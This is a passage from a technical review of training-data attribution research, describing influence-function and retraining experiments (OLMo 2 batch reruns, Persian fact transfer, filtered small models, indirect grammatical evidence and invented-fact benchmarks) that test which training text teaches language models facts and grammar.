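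Influential documents may contain procedures without being influential because of them. Matlin and colleagues warn that a readable description of influential text is only a hypothesis, since the text's structure, its source or the words it shares with the query could produce the same score. One top-ranked document for a slope question was about lunar eclipses, and Ruis and colleagues suspect its ranking was noise.

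### The opposite reading and what the study left out

The main limitation is the sample of 5 million documents. Ruis and colleagues note that the models may retrieve their reasoning steps from documents so rare that the sample included none of the important ones. In that case, the study would have ranked only fairly uninfluential documents, and a search of the full corpus might have found the answers near the top of the ranking.

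They think this is unlikely. The documents that ranked high were clearly relevant, many answers to individual steps were in the sample without ranking high, and the correlations within each type of problem were much weaker for the control questions. They also find it implausible that a model would depend on rare documents for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers. This argument is the most convincing for the arithmetic questions, because a step such as 7 − 4 = 3 must appear very often in any large corpus. The correlations are weaker evidence, since they describe only the documents in the sample, and a missing document could have had more influence than any of them.

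The influence scores also cover only pretraining documents, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. Ruis and colleagues justify leaving out the fine-tuning data with earlier findings that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. Still, fine-tuning could have taught the models to set out their solutions in steps, and the layout clearly affected the correlations. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning. Difficult examples of both mathematics and code most influenced mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks most influenced reasoning about code.

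The scores also leave out the model's attention parameters, which control how it combines information from different positions in a text. Other research has linked some forms of reasoning to attention. The particular numbers in a question had little effect on the correlations, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that attention may handle them. If so, the study could have missed influence on the part of the answer that changes between questions.

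Ruis and colleagues tested the influence estimates by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 and fine-tuned again. Accuracy was 38% without the examples EK-FAC ranked highest, 43% without those TracIn ranked highest, and 57% without a random selection. This is good evidence that EK-FAC finds examples that affect accuracy. But nobody retrained the Command R models without the slope documents, so the claim that those documents taught the models to calculate slopes depends on an estimate.

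### Later tests of learning from procedures

*Programming by Backprop* tests whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from a description alone. Cook, Sapora, Ruis and colleagues (2025) invented short Python functions that no model could have seen before. They first fine-tuned models on the code of 100 functions together with examples of those functions in use, then trained them on the code of another 100 functions without examples. Qwen3-14B then gave the right output for the second group 37% of the time, without seeing the code in the prompt.

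Either stage of training alone had little or no effect. The model had to learn how code relates to behavior before it could learn a new behavior from code. After that, one piece of code had as much effect as up to 100 worked examples. This is direct evidence that adding a document to the training data can teach a model answers the document doesn't contain, although the models were still less reliable than with the code in the prompt. It also suggests that a formula's influence depends on what else the model has learned.

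Two studies from 2025 found that models can solve problems beyond those in their training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters after replacing 0.09% of its data with mathematical problems. It learned to solve harder problems than any it had seen, including one that took 11 steps. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports 60% accuracy on slope calculations when the training examples covered only a limited part of the possible problems.

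*Too Big to Think* (2025) provides contrary evidence. A small model trained on arithmetic could solve single-digit problems it had never seen, but its accuracy fell sharply when the numbers went up to 19. The study concludes that the model had not learned a general procedure. Ruis and colleagues also restricted the numbers in their questions, using 0 to 20 for arithmetic, so their results don't show how far the Command R models could extend what they had learned. They also accept that models sometimes retrieve answers when reasoning. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) links some errors in models' written reasoning to memorized text.

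None of these studies reran the comparison between factual and reasoning questions, but *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) finds a similar contrast by a different method. It counts how often related phrases from a question and its answer occur together in the Pythia models' training data, and measures how closely the models' output probabilities follow those counts. Larger models relied more on memorization for factual questions and gave more novel answers to reasoning questions.

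*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) supports the findings about sources of data with tests that removed one dataset at a time from the training data of small models. Code helped with mathematics more than mathematical text helped with code. Wikipedia contributed little to either, but the models needed it for factual knowledge. Removing a large collection of educational web pages did the most damage to coding, mathematics and factual knowledge alike. Much of what a model needs for reasoning may therefore come from ordinary text that no one would label as a procedure.

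## OLMo 2 retrained without the passages that mention a fact

A second complete pretraining run takes too much computing power, so nobody retrained the Command R models or the 8-billion-parameter TrackStar model without selected passages. Repeating a short stretch of training takes far less. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two models from early in pretraining, changed the next batch of documents, and repeated the training on the changed batch. Without the documents that name both entities of a fact, the models learned fewer facts but still learned many. The passages that a simple text search finds are therefore causes of factual answers, but not the only ones.

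Other researchers had already changed pretraining data to study facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) removed every document in which the key terms of certain factual questions co-occur, then trained a new model from scratch. This removed 30% of the data, and a cut that large can affect a model in other ways, such as changing how often it reads certain words. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind TrackStar, inserted invented text partway through pretraining. They compared repeated passages with paraphrased ones and tracked how the model learned and forgot their content. Nadkarni and colleagues used real facts and mostly made much smaller changes.

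### Repeating a short stretch of training

The experiment used the versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion (1B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. Their training data are public, in the original order, so researchers can start from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and repeat what came next. The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model had just learned at a certain checkpoint. It must have answered wrongly at every earlier checkpoint, and correctly from this one until step 10,000 (1B) or 30,000 (7B).
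2. Search the batch of documents just before that checkpoint for documents that match these facts.
3. Replace them with unrelated documents from the next batch. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals.
4. Go back to the previous checkpoint, train on the changed batch with the original settings, and compare the result with a rerun on the unchanged batch.

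The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset with a sentence template for each type of relation, such as "The capital city of France is". The model chose from a list of candidate answers. Nadkarni and colleagues tried removing documents that name both entities, such as France and Paris, and separately tried removing documents that name either one. They trained the model five times for each condition.

| Model and training steps | Facts tested | Documents replaced, both entities named | Documents replaced, either entity named |
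|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

The wider removal replaced many documents, changing between 28% and 53% of the tokens in a batch, because many of the answers are countries, languages or companies, which web pages mention often. For the 1B model, the wider removal covered five fewer facts in each batch.

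### Which removals stopped the learning

Replacing the documents that name both entities lowered accuracy in all four batches. Accuracy still stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer for each type of relation, so these documents were not the only reason the model learned the facts. Replacing every document that names either entity completely suppressed the learning in all four batches. Neither replacement had much effect on accuracy for the other ParaRel facts.

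Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose facts that the original model had learned one batch later and moved the documents that name both entities into the earlier batch. Accuracy rose well above the baseline each time but never reached 100%. This may be partly because a model with less training learns less from the same text.

In another test, the researchers replaced the documents about a pair such as France and Paris with documents that express the same relation for other entities. If training on documents about other capitals helps a model learn that Paris is the capital of France, this should do less damage than random replacements. The damage was about the same, which suggests that the specific pair matters. But the models had probably already been trained on many documents about capitals, so a few more may have added little to what they had learned about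 capitals in general.

Many exam questions, such as what herpetologists study, don't concern a pair of named entities. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for documents with BM25 and with Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which compares embeddings. The multiple-choice questions came from SciQ and OpenBookQA, which cover science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question, which made up 3.5% to 21.3% of the batch, and trained three times per condition.

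| Model and questions | Accuracy, unchanged batch | Change without BM25's documents | Change without DPR's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | −41.5 | −30.4 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | −18.5 | −10.7 |
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | −13.8 | −3.8 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | −30.0 | −25.6 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | −12.7 | −8.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | −38.0 | −27.7 |

In every case, accuracy stayed well above the 25% to 28% that a model would score by always giving the most common answer. In preliminary tests, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference. So documents ranked just below the cutoff probably don't explain the remaining correct answers.

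Choosing BM25 over DPR made a difference in every row, but BM25 also removed more text. For the 1B model on SciQ, BM25's documents contained 18.9% of the batch's tokens, compared with 10.3% for DPR's. The language model GPT-5 also rated BM25's documents relevant to the question more often, so it's hard to tell whether the amount of text removed or its relevance mattered more.

Adding documents had less predictable effects on these questions. For the 7B model on SciQ, moving BM25's documents forward raised accuracy from 11.9% to 59.4%. For the 1B model on MMLU, the same change raised accuracy from 21.3% to only 29.1%, about the same as the majority baseline.

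These results support word matching as a way to find influential text, even though BM25 had low tail-patch scores in the TrackStar experiment. They don't show that BM25 finds the most influential text, because none of the runs removed documents chosen with a gradient method. Nadkarni and colleagues do suggest influence functions as one way to choose the documents.

Nadkarni and colleagues also applied the procedure to gender bias, where the text they changed doesn't state the answer. OLMo 2 was better at working out which person a pronoun refers to when the pronoun's gender fit the stereotype for that person's profession. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention these professions, which changed at most 0.7% of the tokens, and the bias shrank in both models.

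### Identical runs with different results

The reruns on the unchanged batches gave varying results, even though they started from the same parameters and used the same documents in the same order. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to splitting the training calculations across many processors. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences can grow over hundreds of steps.

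The variation was large for facts the model had only just learned. Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the original run got right, but reruns on unchanged data got only 78.0% to 89.8% of the multiple-choice questions right. Reruns also got 11.9% to 21.3% right on questions that the original run got wrong at that point.

The reported falls account for this because they are measured from the average of the reruns. Measured from the original 100%, the fall on SciQ would have been 51.7 points instead of 41.5. Yu and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they repeated the 2023 removal test on a fine-tuned model.

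Chance could explain the smallest effects. The fall of 3.8 points on MMLU is about six of 160 questions, and accuracy after that removal had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across three runs. The OpenBookQA results come from only 47 questions for one model and 50 for the other, so a fall of 8 points means four questions. The SciQ result for the 1B model is much less likely to be due to chance, because it covers 424 questions and the fall is many times larger than the variation between runs.

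If the answers to a tenth or a fifth of newly learned questions can change even when the training data is identical, a removal test of this size can show only that a large group of documents affects a group of facts on average.

### Earlier batches and faulty matches

Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the latest batch. By the end of it, between 67% and 95% of the model's training steps had used unchanged data, depending on the test. The tests count only whether the right answer ranks first, so the model may have nearly learned a fact before the last few hundred steps, when it appeared to learn it. For example, a hypothetical model might give "Lyon" a probability of 31% as the capital of France and "Paris" 30%. A document that doesn't mention Paris and France together could raise the probability of "Paris" just enough to put it first.

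So the documents in earlier batches could explain much of the accuracy that remained after the removal. Nadkarni and colleagues list this among their explanations, along with chains of facts that connect the two entities across several documents, but they didn't test either one.

The searches were also imprecise. When GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents, it found enough information to answer the question in 9.8% to 61.3% of them, depending on the dataset and the search method. Between 39.8% and 91.8% were at least on the right topic. GPT-5 agreed only moderately with a human judge (Cohen's kappa 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), but many of the removed documents clearly didn't state the fact. The fall in accuracy therefore measures the combined effect of removing statements of the fact and related text, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the statements.

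A search can also miss documents that do state the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues searched for the exact names of the ParaRel entities, but writers often use other names. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities in English Wikipedia using its links, a program that identifies entities from context, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. With these labels, a search for the city of Buffalo can find a passage that refers to it only as "his hometown". For 66% to 80% of the entities tested, the search that used labels found more correct mentions than searches for names did. Adding nicknames to the name search made it worse, because several things often share a nickname. In the largest result lists, only 27% of the results from one such expanded search were correct, compared with over 97% from the search that used the labels.

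Gottesman and colleagues also trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on this labelled text. The models' accuracy correlated more closely with the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer than with the number that mention either one alone. This agrees with the OLMo 2 results, but only a change to the training data can show that the passages caused the higher accuracy, because common facts differ from rare ones in many other ways.

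Missed documents are a less likely explanation for the result when Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document that names either entity. But that removal was too broad to separate two other explanations. It took out documents about the subject and also documents that mention only the answer, and Chang and colleagues had suggested that documents mentioning only the answer strengthen priors. The model may have failed to learn that a person is French because its training data had nothing about the person, or because it had nothing about France.

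Accuracy on other facts stayed stable, which is evidence against general damage to the model. But the model had learned many of those facts earlier or would not learn them until later, and they were probably less sensitive to a change in one batch. A better control would replace the same amount of text at random and then test the chosen facts.

### Persian facts without Persian sentences about them

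Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They also removed the sentences about the subject while leaving other mentions of the answer in place. They mainly wanted to find out whether a model that learns facts in English can use them in Persian. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in. They removed different sentences from each version of the Persian corpus.

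The test covered 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. In the harder version, the wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. In the easier version, the wrong answers were random answers to the same type of question. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy, similar wrong answers | Accuracy, random wrong answers |
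|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without random sentences that name no tested entity | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

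On the harder version, training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English-only model. Removing the sentences that name both the subject and the answer eliminated only a third of this gain, while removing every sentence that names the subject eliminated about two thirds. Removing nearly as much text at random had almost no effect, so accuracy fell because of the missing facts rather than the smaller corpus.

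The model could have carried some of the surviving facts over from English, so Oji and colleagues looked at facts that each model got wrong in English. Persian accuracy on these facts was 32.1% with the complete text and 30.1% without the sentences that name both the subject and the answer. It fell to 24.4% without any sentence that names the subject, almost the same as the English-only model's 24.1%. Most of what the model learned about these facts therefore came from Persian sentences that name the subject but not the answer.

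Oji and colleagues suspect that the model connects information across sentences. For example, a biography might name Albert Einstein in one sentence and say "He died in Princeton" in the next. Their method would keep both sentences because neither contains both "Albert Einstein" and "Princeton". They didn't test this explanation, and it applies less to OLMo 2, because Nadkarni and colleagues searched whole documents and would have caught such a biography. The two studies may therefore have missed different kinds of text.

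Surprisingly, accuracy was lower with the neutral sentences, which mention the subject but give no information about the fact, than without any mention of the subject. Repeated mentions of a subject were therefore not enough to help the model answer questions about it. The researchers suggest that the neutral sentences gave the model a shallow representation of the subject that weakened what it had learned from English, or that so much repeated text was harmful in itself.

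The difference between the last two columns shows how guessing can raise a score. Even without any Persian sentences about the subject, accuracy was 10 points higher when the wrong answers were random. A model that links Persian names with Iran can rule out Berlin and Toronto as a birthplace, but that link doesn't help it choose between Shiraz and Isfahan. The majority baseline for OLMo 2 doesn't account for these guesses, because it gives the same answer whatever the subject's name is. Some of the accuracy that remained after Nadkarni and colleagues removed the passages that mention a fact could therefore come from educated guesses.

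### Facts without a matching sentence

Christoph and colleagues trained eight small models on Wikipedia. The models got 79% to 89% of facts right when at least 1,024 sentences named both entities in the fact, but only 26% to 33% of other facts.

The fitted curve's estimate of 12% for facts with no matching sentence is rough. The curve is too low for common facts, so it may also be wrong for facts with no matching sentence. For the model that learned most efficiently, the curve predicts 62% accuracy at 1,024 sentences and 78% at 100,000, but the model got 85% of all the facts with 1,024 or more sentences right.

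Christoph and colleagues' count also misses statements that use "she" or "the company" instead of a name, or that spread a fact over two sentences, and *LMEnt* suggests there are many of these. Counts of matching sentences therefore can't show how many facts a model gets right without being trained on text that states them.

Retraining without a fact's only known source gives more direct evidence. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) identified facts that seem to occur in only one Wikipedia article and compared their models with one trained without those articles. That model could still predict some of the facts. Ghosal and colleagues call these "inferred facts" and think the model works them out from knowledge that other articles share or from the most similar remaining article.

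This test avoids the problem of earlier batches because the articles were left out of the retraining. But a prediction counts as correct if the right answer is more probable than the average of several wrong ones, even if it doesn't rank first. This standard is low enough that a model could often meet it by guessing from a name. The researchers also used an automatic comparison of meaning to check that each fact occurs in only one article, and it may have missed a second statement elsewhere in the roughly 6 million articles.

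## Small models trained with and without chosen facts: the Copenhagen experiment

Nadkarni and colleagues retrained OLMo 2 without the text that mentions a fact, but didn't check whether a gradient method would have ranked that text highly. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen checked this with models small enough to train from scratch. Influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top far more often than chance would. But at best about a third of the top ten sentences for a fact named both of its entities, and most of the others named just one.

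### Finding queries that depend on the removed text

The experiment had three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a fact or a grammatical construction, and split the corpus into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
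3. Score training sentences by their influence on those queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The TrackStar experiment had no equivalent of the second step, so its model might have answered correctly even without the passages that a method missed. A method has more clearly failed if it misses sentences that the model needs in its training data to get a query right.

### Subtracting the influence on a wrong answer

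A sentence can influence the completion "Paris is in France" for reasons that have little to do with the answer, for example because it mentions Paris. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore calculated each sentence's influence on a wrong completion too, and ranked sentences by the difference, called the influence contrast:

contrast = influence on "Paris is in France" − influence on "Paris is in Germany"

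Influence here means the estimated effect of removing the sentence from the training data. These invented scores show how the subtraction works:

| Training sentence | Influence on "France" | Influence on "Germany" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Wine exports from France fell. | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Paris was cold that winter. | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
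| Munich is in Germany. | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The subtraction cancels the influence of the sentence about the weather, which supports both completions equally, but not the influence of the sentence about wine, which makes "France" more likely without mentioning Paris.

The idea comes from Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, who wanted to find the training examples behind errors in machine-written summaries (*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, 2022). They pointed out that making a wrong output less likely doesn't make the right one more likely, because a language model can produce many other outputs. In one test, they planted errors in the training summaries, such as "China" in place of "England". The gradient method TracIn was worse than BM25 at finding these errors, but a method that combined the contrast with two other changes found nearly all of them.

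In ordinary use, a researcher may not know the right answer or have a suitable wrong one to compare it with. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked sentences by their influence on the right completion alone. For facts, this changed the TrackStar and K-FAC rankings only slightly.

### The models and the facts

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The main results for facts come from two models with 356 million parameters. They trained one on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia.

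The 7,731 facts came from *BEAR* (2024), a multiple-choice benchmark that gives three wordings for each relation, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three. The Wikipedia model met this standard for 13.4% of the facts. Christoph and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on the same version of Wikipedia and reported scores of 28% and 30%, but the benchmark's usual scoring doesn't require a model to get every wording right.

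The Common Corpus model got only 3.6% of the facts right, probably because its training text contains little about them. For 77% of the facts, no sentence in the corpus names both entities, compared with 24% for Wikipedia. The benchmark's creators warn that it probably favors models trained on Wikipedia, since they chose entities that Wikipedia covers well. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested only "supported" facts, whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences of the training corpus. This left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

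For each supported fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that names both entities. They also removed sentences that name only one of the two, unless that entity appears in 30,000 or more sentences. They made this exception because removing every mention of a country such as France would have changed the corpus too much. In total, they removed 0.61% of the sentences from Common Corpus and 1.20% from Wikipedia.

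### More than half of the known facts survived

The filtered models were almost as accurate on the supported facts as the full models. Their accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower for Common Corpus and 3.2 points lower for Wikipedia.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 601 | 3,221 |
| Full model right | 113 (18.8%) | 659 (20.5%) |
| Filtered model right | 91 (15.1%) | 556 (17.3%) |
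| Both models right | 61 | 398 |
| Only the full model right | 52 | 261 |
| Only the filtered model right | 30 | 158 |

These falls are small partly because the full models got few facts right. Of those facts, the filtered models got 46% wrong for Common Corpus and 40% wrong for Wikipedia. They still got more than half right without training on the sentences that name both entities.

The filter looked for names, aliases and words such as "French", so it probably missed some statements that use only a pronoun. The filtered models may also have guessed some answers correctly from the subject's name. Always guessing the most common answer would explain few of their correct answers, because the benchmark's creators designed it to reduce the effect of common answers.

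The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the row above it. The filtered Wikipedia model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about one fact can help with another. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw may no longer rank "Warsaw" above "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

Chance could also explain these gains. The two models started with the same parameters but were trained on their sentences in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once. Even with identical data, we would expect each model to get some facts right that the other got wrong, in roughly equal numbers. If the 158 gains were all due to chance, a similar number of the 261 losses could be too. Training a second model on the full data in a different order would have shown how many answers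 change without filtering.

This matters because Sindlinger and colleagues judged the influence functions on the 52 and 261 lost facts. If the model lost a fact by chance, the removed sentences weren't necessarily the reason it had known the fact, and a method that ranked other sentences higher may have been right. Sindlinger and colleagues also repeated the analysis with stricter definitions of learning, which required a model to prefer the right answer by a clear margin. For Wikipedia, learned facts had the largest advantage in recovery over other facts when the full model had to meet a much higher standard than the filtered one. Some of the weak recovery in the main results may therefore come from facts that the filtered model only narrowly lost.

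### Sentences that name one entity

The third step compared three ways to calculate influence: gradient similarity, which makes no correction for curvature; K-FAC, adapted to compressed gradients; and TrackStar without its division by √V. All three scaled gradients to equal length.

TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. But at most 35% of the top ten sentences for Common Corpus, and at most 26% for Wikipedia, named both entities in the fact. A perfect method could have scored 100%, since every supported fact had at least ten such sentences. Both results are far above chance, since a random selection would score 0.002% if 100 of 5 million sentences named both entities.

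A search of the whole corpus would probably have given lower scores. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues searched all the sentences they had removed for it but only 5 million others, about 3% of the corpus. Some of the sentences they did not search could have displaced the removed ones from the top ten.

Sindlinger and colleagues also sorted K-FAC's top-ten sentences for the Wikipedia model by content. Of these, 66% named only one of the fact's entities and 19% named both. A few expressed the fact's relation but not its subject, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a query about the capital of France. These last sentences resemble the passage about Gerlaw City that TrackStar ranked first for the Disneyland query.

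A sentence such as "The train from Paris crossed France overnight" would count among the 19%, though it doesn't state that Paris is in France. So the share of sentences that entail the fact is probably below 19%, unless many other sentences state it without using both names.

A sentence with only one name is also not necessarily a mistake by K-FAC. The filter removed many such sentences from the corpus, which may be partly why the filtered model lost the fact. If models connect information across the sentences of a biography, as Oji and colleagues suspect, those sentences would not count as successes here either. Sentences with one name are also much more common than sentences with both. Sindlinger and colleagues think this supports the view that models learn priors about which answers are likely.

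### Why short fragments rank high

About 22% of K-FAC's top sentences for the Wikipedia model had no finite verb. One was "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named one of the right entities but gave almost no information about it.

Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of gradients to equal length. One relevant name makes up a larger part of a short sentence's gradient than of a long one's. Suppose all token gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular, and a relevant name's gradient has a similarity of 0.6 with the query's. A fragment with four tokens, one of them relevant, scores 0.6/√4 = 0.30. A sentence with 25 tokens, close to the Wikipedia average, scores only (0.6 + 0.6)/√25 = 0.24, even if it names both entities. Without scaling, the fragment would score 0.6 and the full sentence 1.2.

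The example is simplified, and the experiment includes no unscaled results that could confirm the explanation. Without scaling, long sentences might fill the top of the ranking instead, as long passages did for TrackStar. But if the explanation is right, the scoring formula causes some of the gap between attribution and influence in this experiment. Training on "Buenos Aires, October 23." might have very little effect on what the model knows about the city.

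### BM25 and the contrast score

BM25 did worse than the best influence function on facts, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. The reason is that the contrast removes the information BM25 needs. For a sentence that contains "Paris" and "France", and ignoring BM25's adjustment for length, the contrast is

(weight of "Paris" + weight of "France") − weight of "Paris" = weight of "France"

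A sentence about Lyon and France gets the same score, because "Paris" occurs in both completions and cancels out, so BM25 matches any mention of France. BM25's results improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct completion, so this comparison isn't good evidence that influence functions are better at finding statements of facts.

With the same subtraction, BM25 scored 100% on one of the grammar tests. The right and wrong sentences differed only in a pronoun, such as "himself" or "herself", so BM25 searched for sentences containing the right pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues had also used these pronouns to decide which sentences counted as examples, so a perfect score was easy to reach.

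### Grammatical constructions

The grammar tests used the same three steps, with a construction in place of a fact. The model had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus:

| Right and wrong sentence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | K-FAC's top ten with the construction |
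|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

K-FAC was the best influence function for all four constructions. The first row shows that these methods can mostly recover the expected text in some cases. But even a result of 30% isn't directly comparable with the results for facts, because a common construction occurs in far more sentences than a single fact does, so a method has more chances to find one.

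Removing the examples reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the constructions, but not for "there are few", probably in part because the filter missed some examples. In a sample checked by hand, the filter caught 78% of the sentences with this construction and 62% of the questions with "which". If K-FAC ranked a missed example in the top ten, that would also count as a failure.

Most of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant to the grammar. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help because it connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For "I'm not playing anymore", a relevant sentence might contain only a negation or only a word like "anymore". Linguists call such sentences indirect evidence. A learner could use them to work out how the construction behaves, even though they don't contain it.

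### Tests of indirect evidence

Models can also learn grammar from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which combine "a" with a plural noun. Models trained on 100 million words got 70% of the test items right. Models trained without any of the 2,448 detected examples of the construction got 47% right, when guessing would score 6.25%. Accuracy fell further when Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases that treat a plural as a single unit, such as "a few days is all we need".

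*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (2024) reports similar results for a much wider range of constructions. Removing the direct examples of a construction usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The filters left related sentences in the corpus, such as "Mary's brother hurt himself" when the test concerned reflexive pronouns in sentences with relative clauses. These results imply that other text helped, but they don't show which text.

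Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find that text and then removed it. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested 15 constructions. For each one, they set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained. For every construction and every model, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12.

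The effect of removing sentences was also fairly specific to each construction. Removing the influential sentences for one construction lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but removing those for a different construction lowered it by only 0.3. Park and colleagues reported no check for side effects in their removal test. Direct examples of a construction made up at most 34% of the 60,000 sentences that most influenced it, so Dai and colleagues also found that most of the influential text doesn't contain the thing being tested.

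Where there were enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of them lowered accuracy less than removing the influential indirect sentences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high influence. The largest drops also mostly involved constructions that the models had barely learned, where accuracy might be easy to disrupt. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand whether their filters had missed any direct examples, though they expect the filters missed few.

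A study with invented words suggests the opposite. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences with new words to a small model's training text, up to 100 times each. A model could learn that an invented name goes with "himself" from a sentence that used the two together. It rarely learned this from a sentence saying, for example, that the same name "helped his friend", although a person could easily make the connection.

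The two sets of results may be compatible because they concern different kinds of learning. Dai and colleagues tested general rules, which a model can pick up from thousands of sentences about different people and things. Oba and colleagues tested a property of one word, which a model can learn only from sentences containing that word. A fact such as Paris being in France is more like a property of one word, although a model can sometimes guess a fact from a name.

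Indirect evidence is also harder to judge for facts than for grammar. Linguistic theory gives reasons why "the boy hurt his knee" should help with "the boy hurt himself", but Dai and colleagues point out that there is no developed theory of which sentences should help a model learn a fact. When a sentence that doesn't state the fact ranks high, the ranking could reflect a real influence or an error in the method. Removing those sentences and retraining would help tell these apart, as it did for grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues removed only sentences chosen by name, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model would lose a fact without the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest.

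## Invented facts with known sources: how much of the gap is measurement error

When a gradient method ranks a passage that doesn't state a fact above one that does, the method may have made a mistake, or the first passage may really have had more influence. With real facts it's hard to tell which, because a model can learn them from names, common answers and related text. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts that no model could already know. On their benchmark, CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), standard gradient methods often missed the only documents that could have taught the model a fact. Two changes to the scoring formula corrected nearly all of these misses on one task and some on another. On real facts, the same changes picked out passages whose removal did more damage, but most of those passages still didn't state the facts.

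### Functions that return a constant and rules for sorting luggage

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented fact. The first kind concerns functions that always return the same value. For example, f2 returns v2 for any number. The researchers added both names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so the model couldn't have learned the link in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a test file. The query is "The output of f2(67) is". No document about f2 contains the words "the output of" or uses an input from 1 to 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a sentence it has read.

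The second kind of fact is a sorting rule. One rule sends luggage to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue if it doesn't, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document states the rule and gives eight worked cases. The query uses the word "valise", which never appears in the documents, and describes a combination of properties that none of the cases has.

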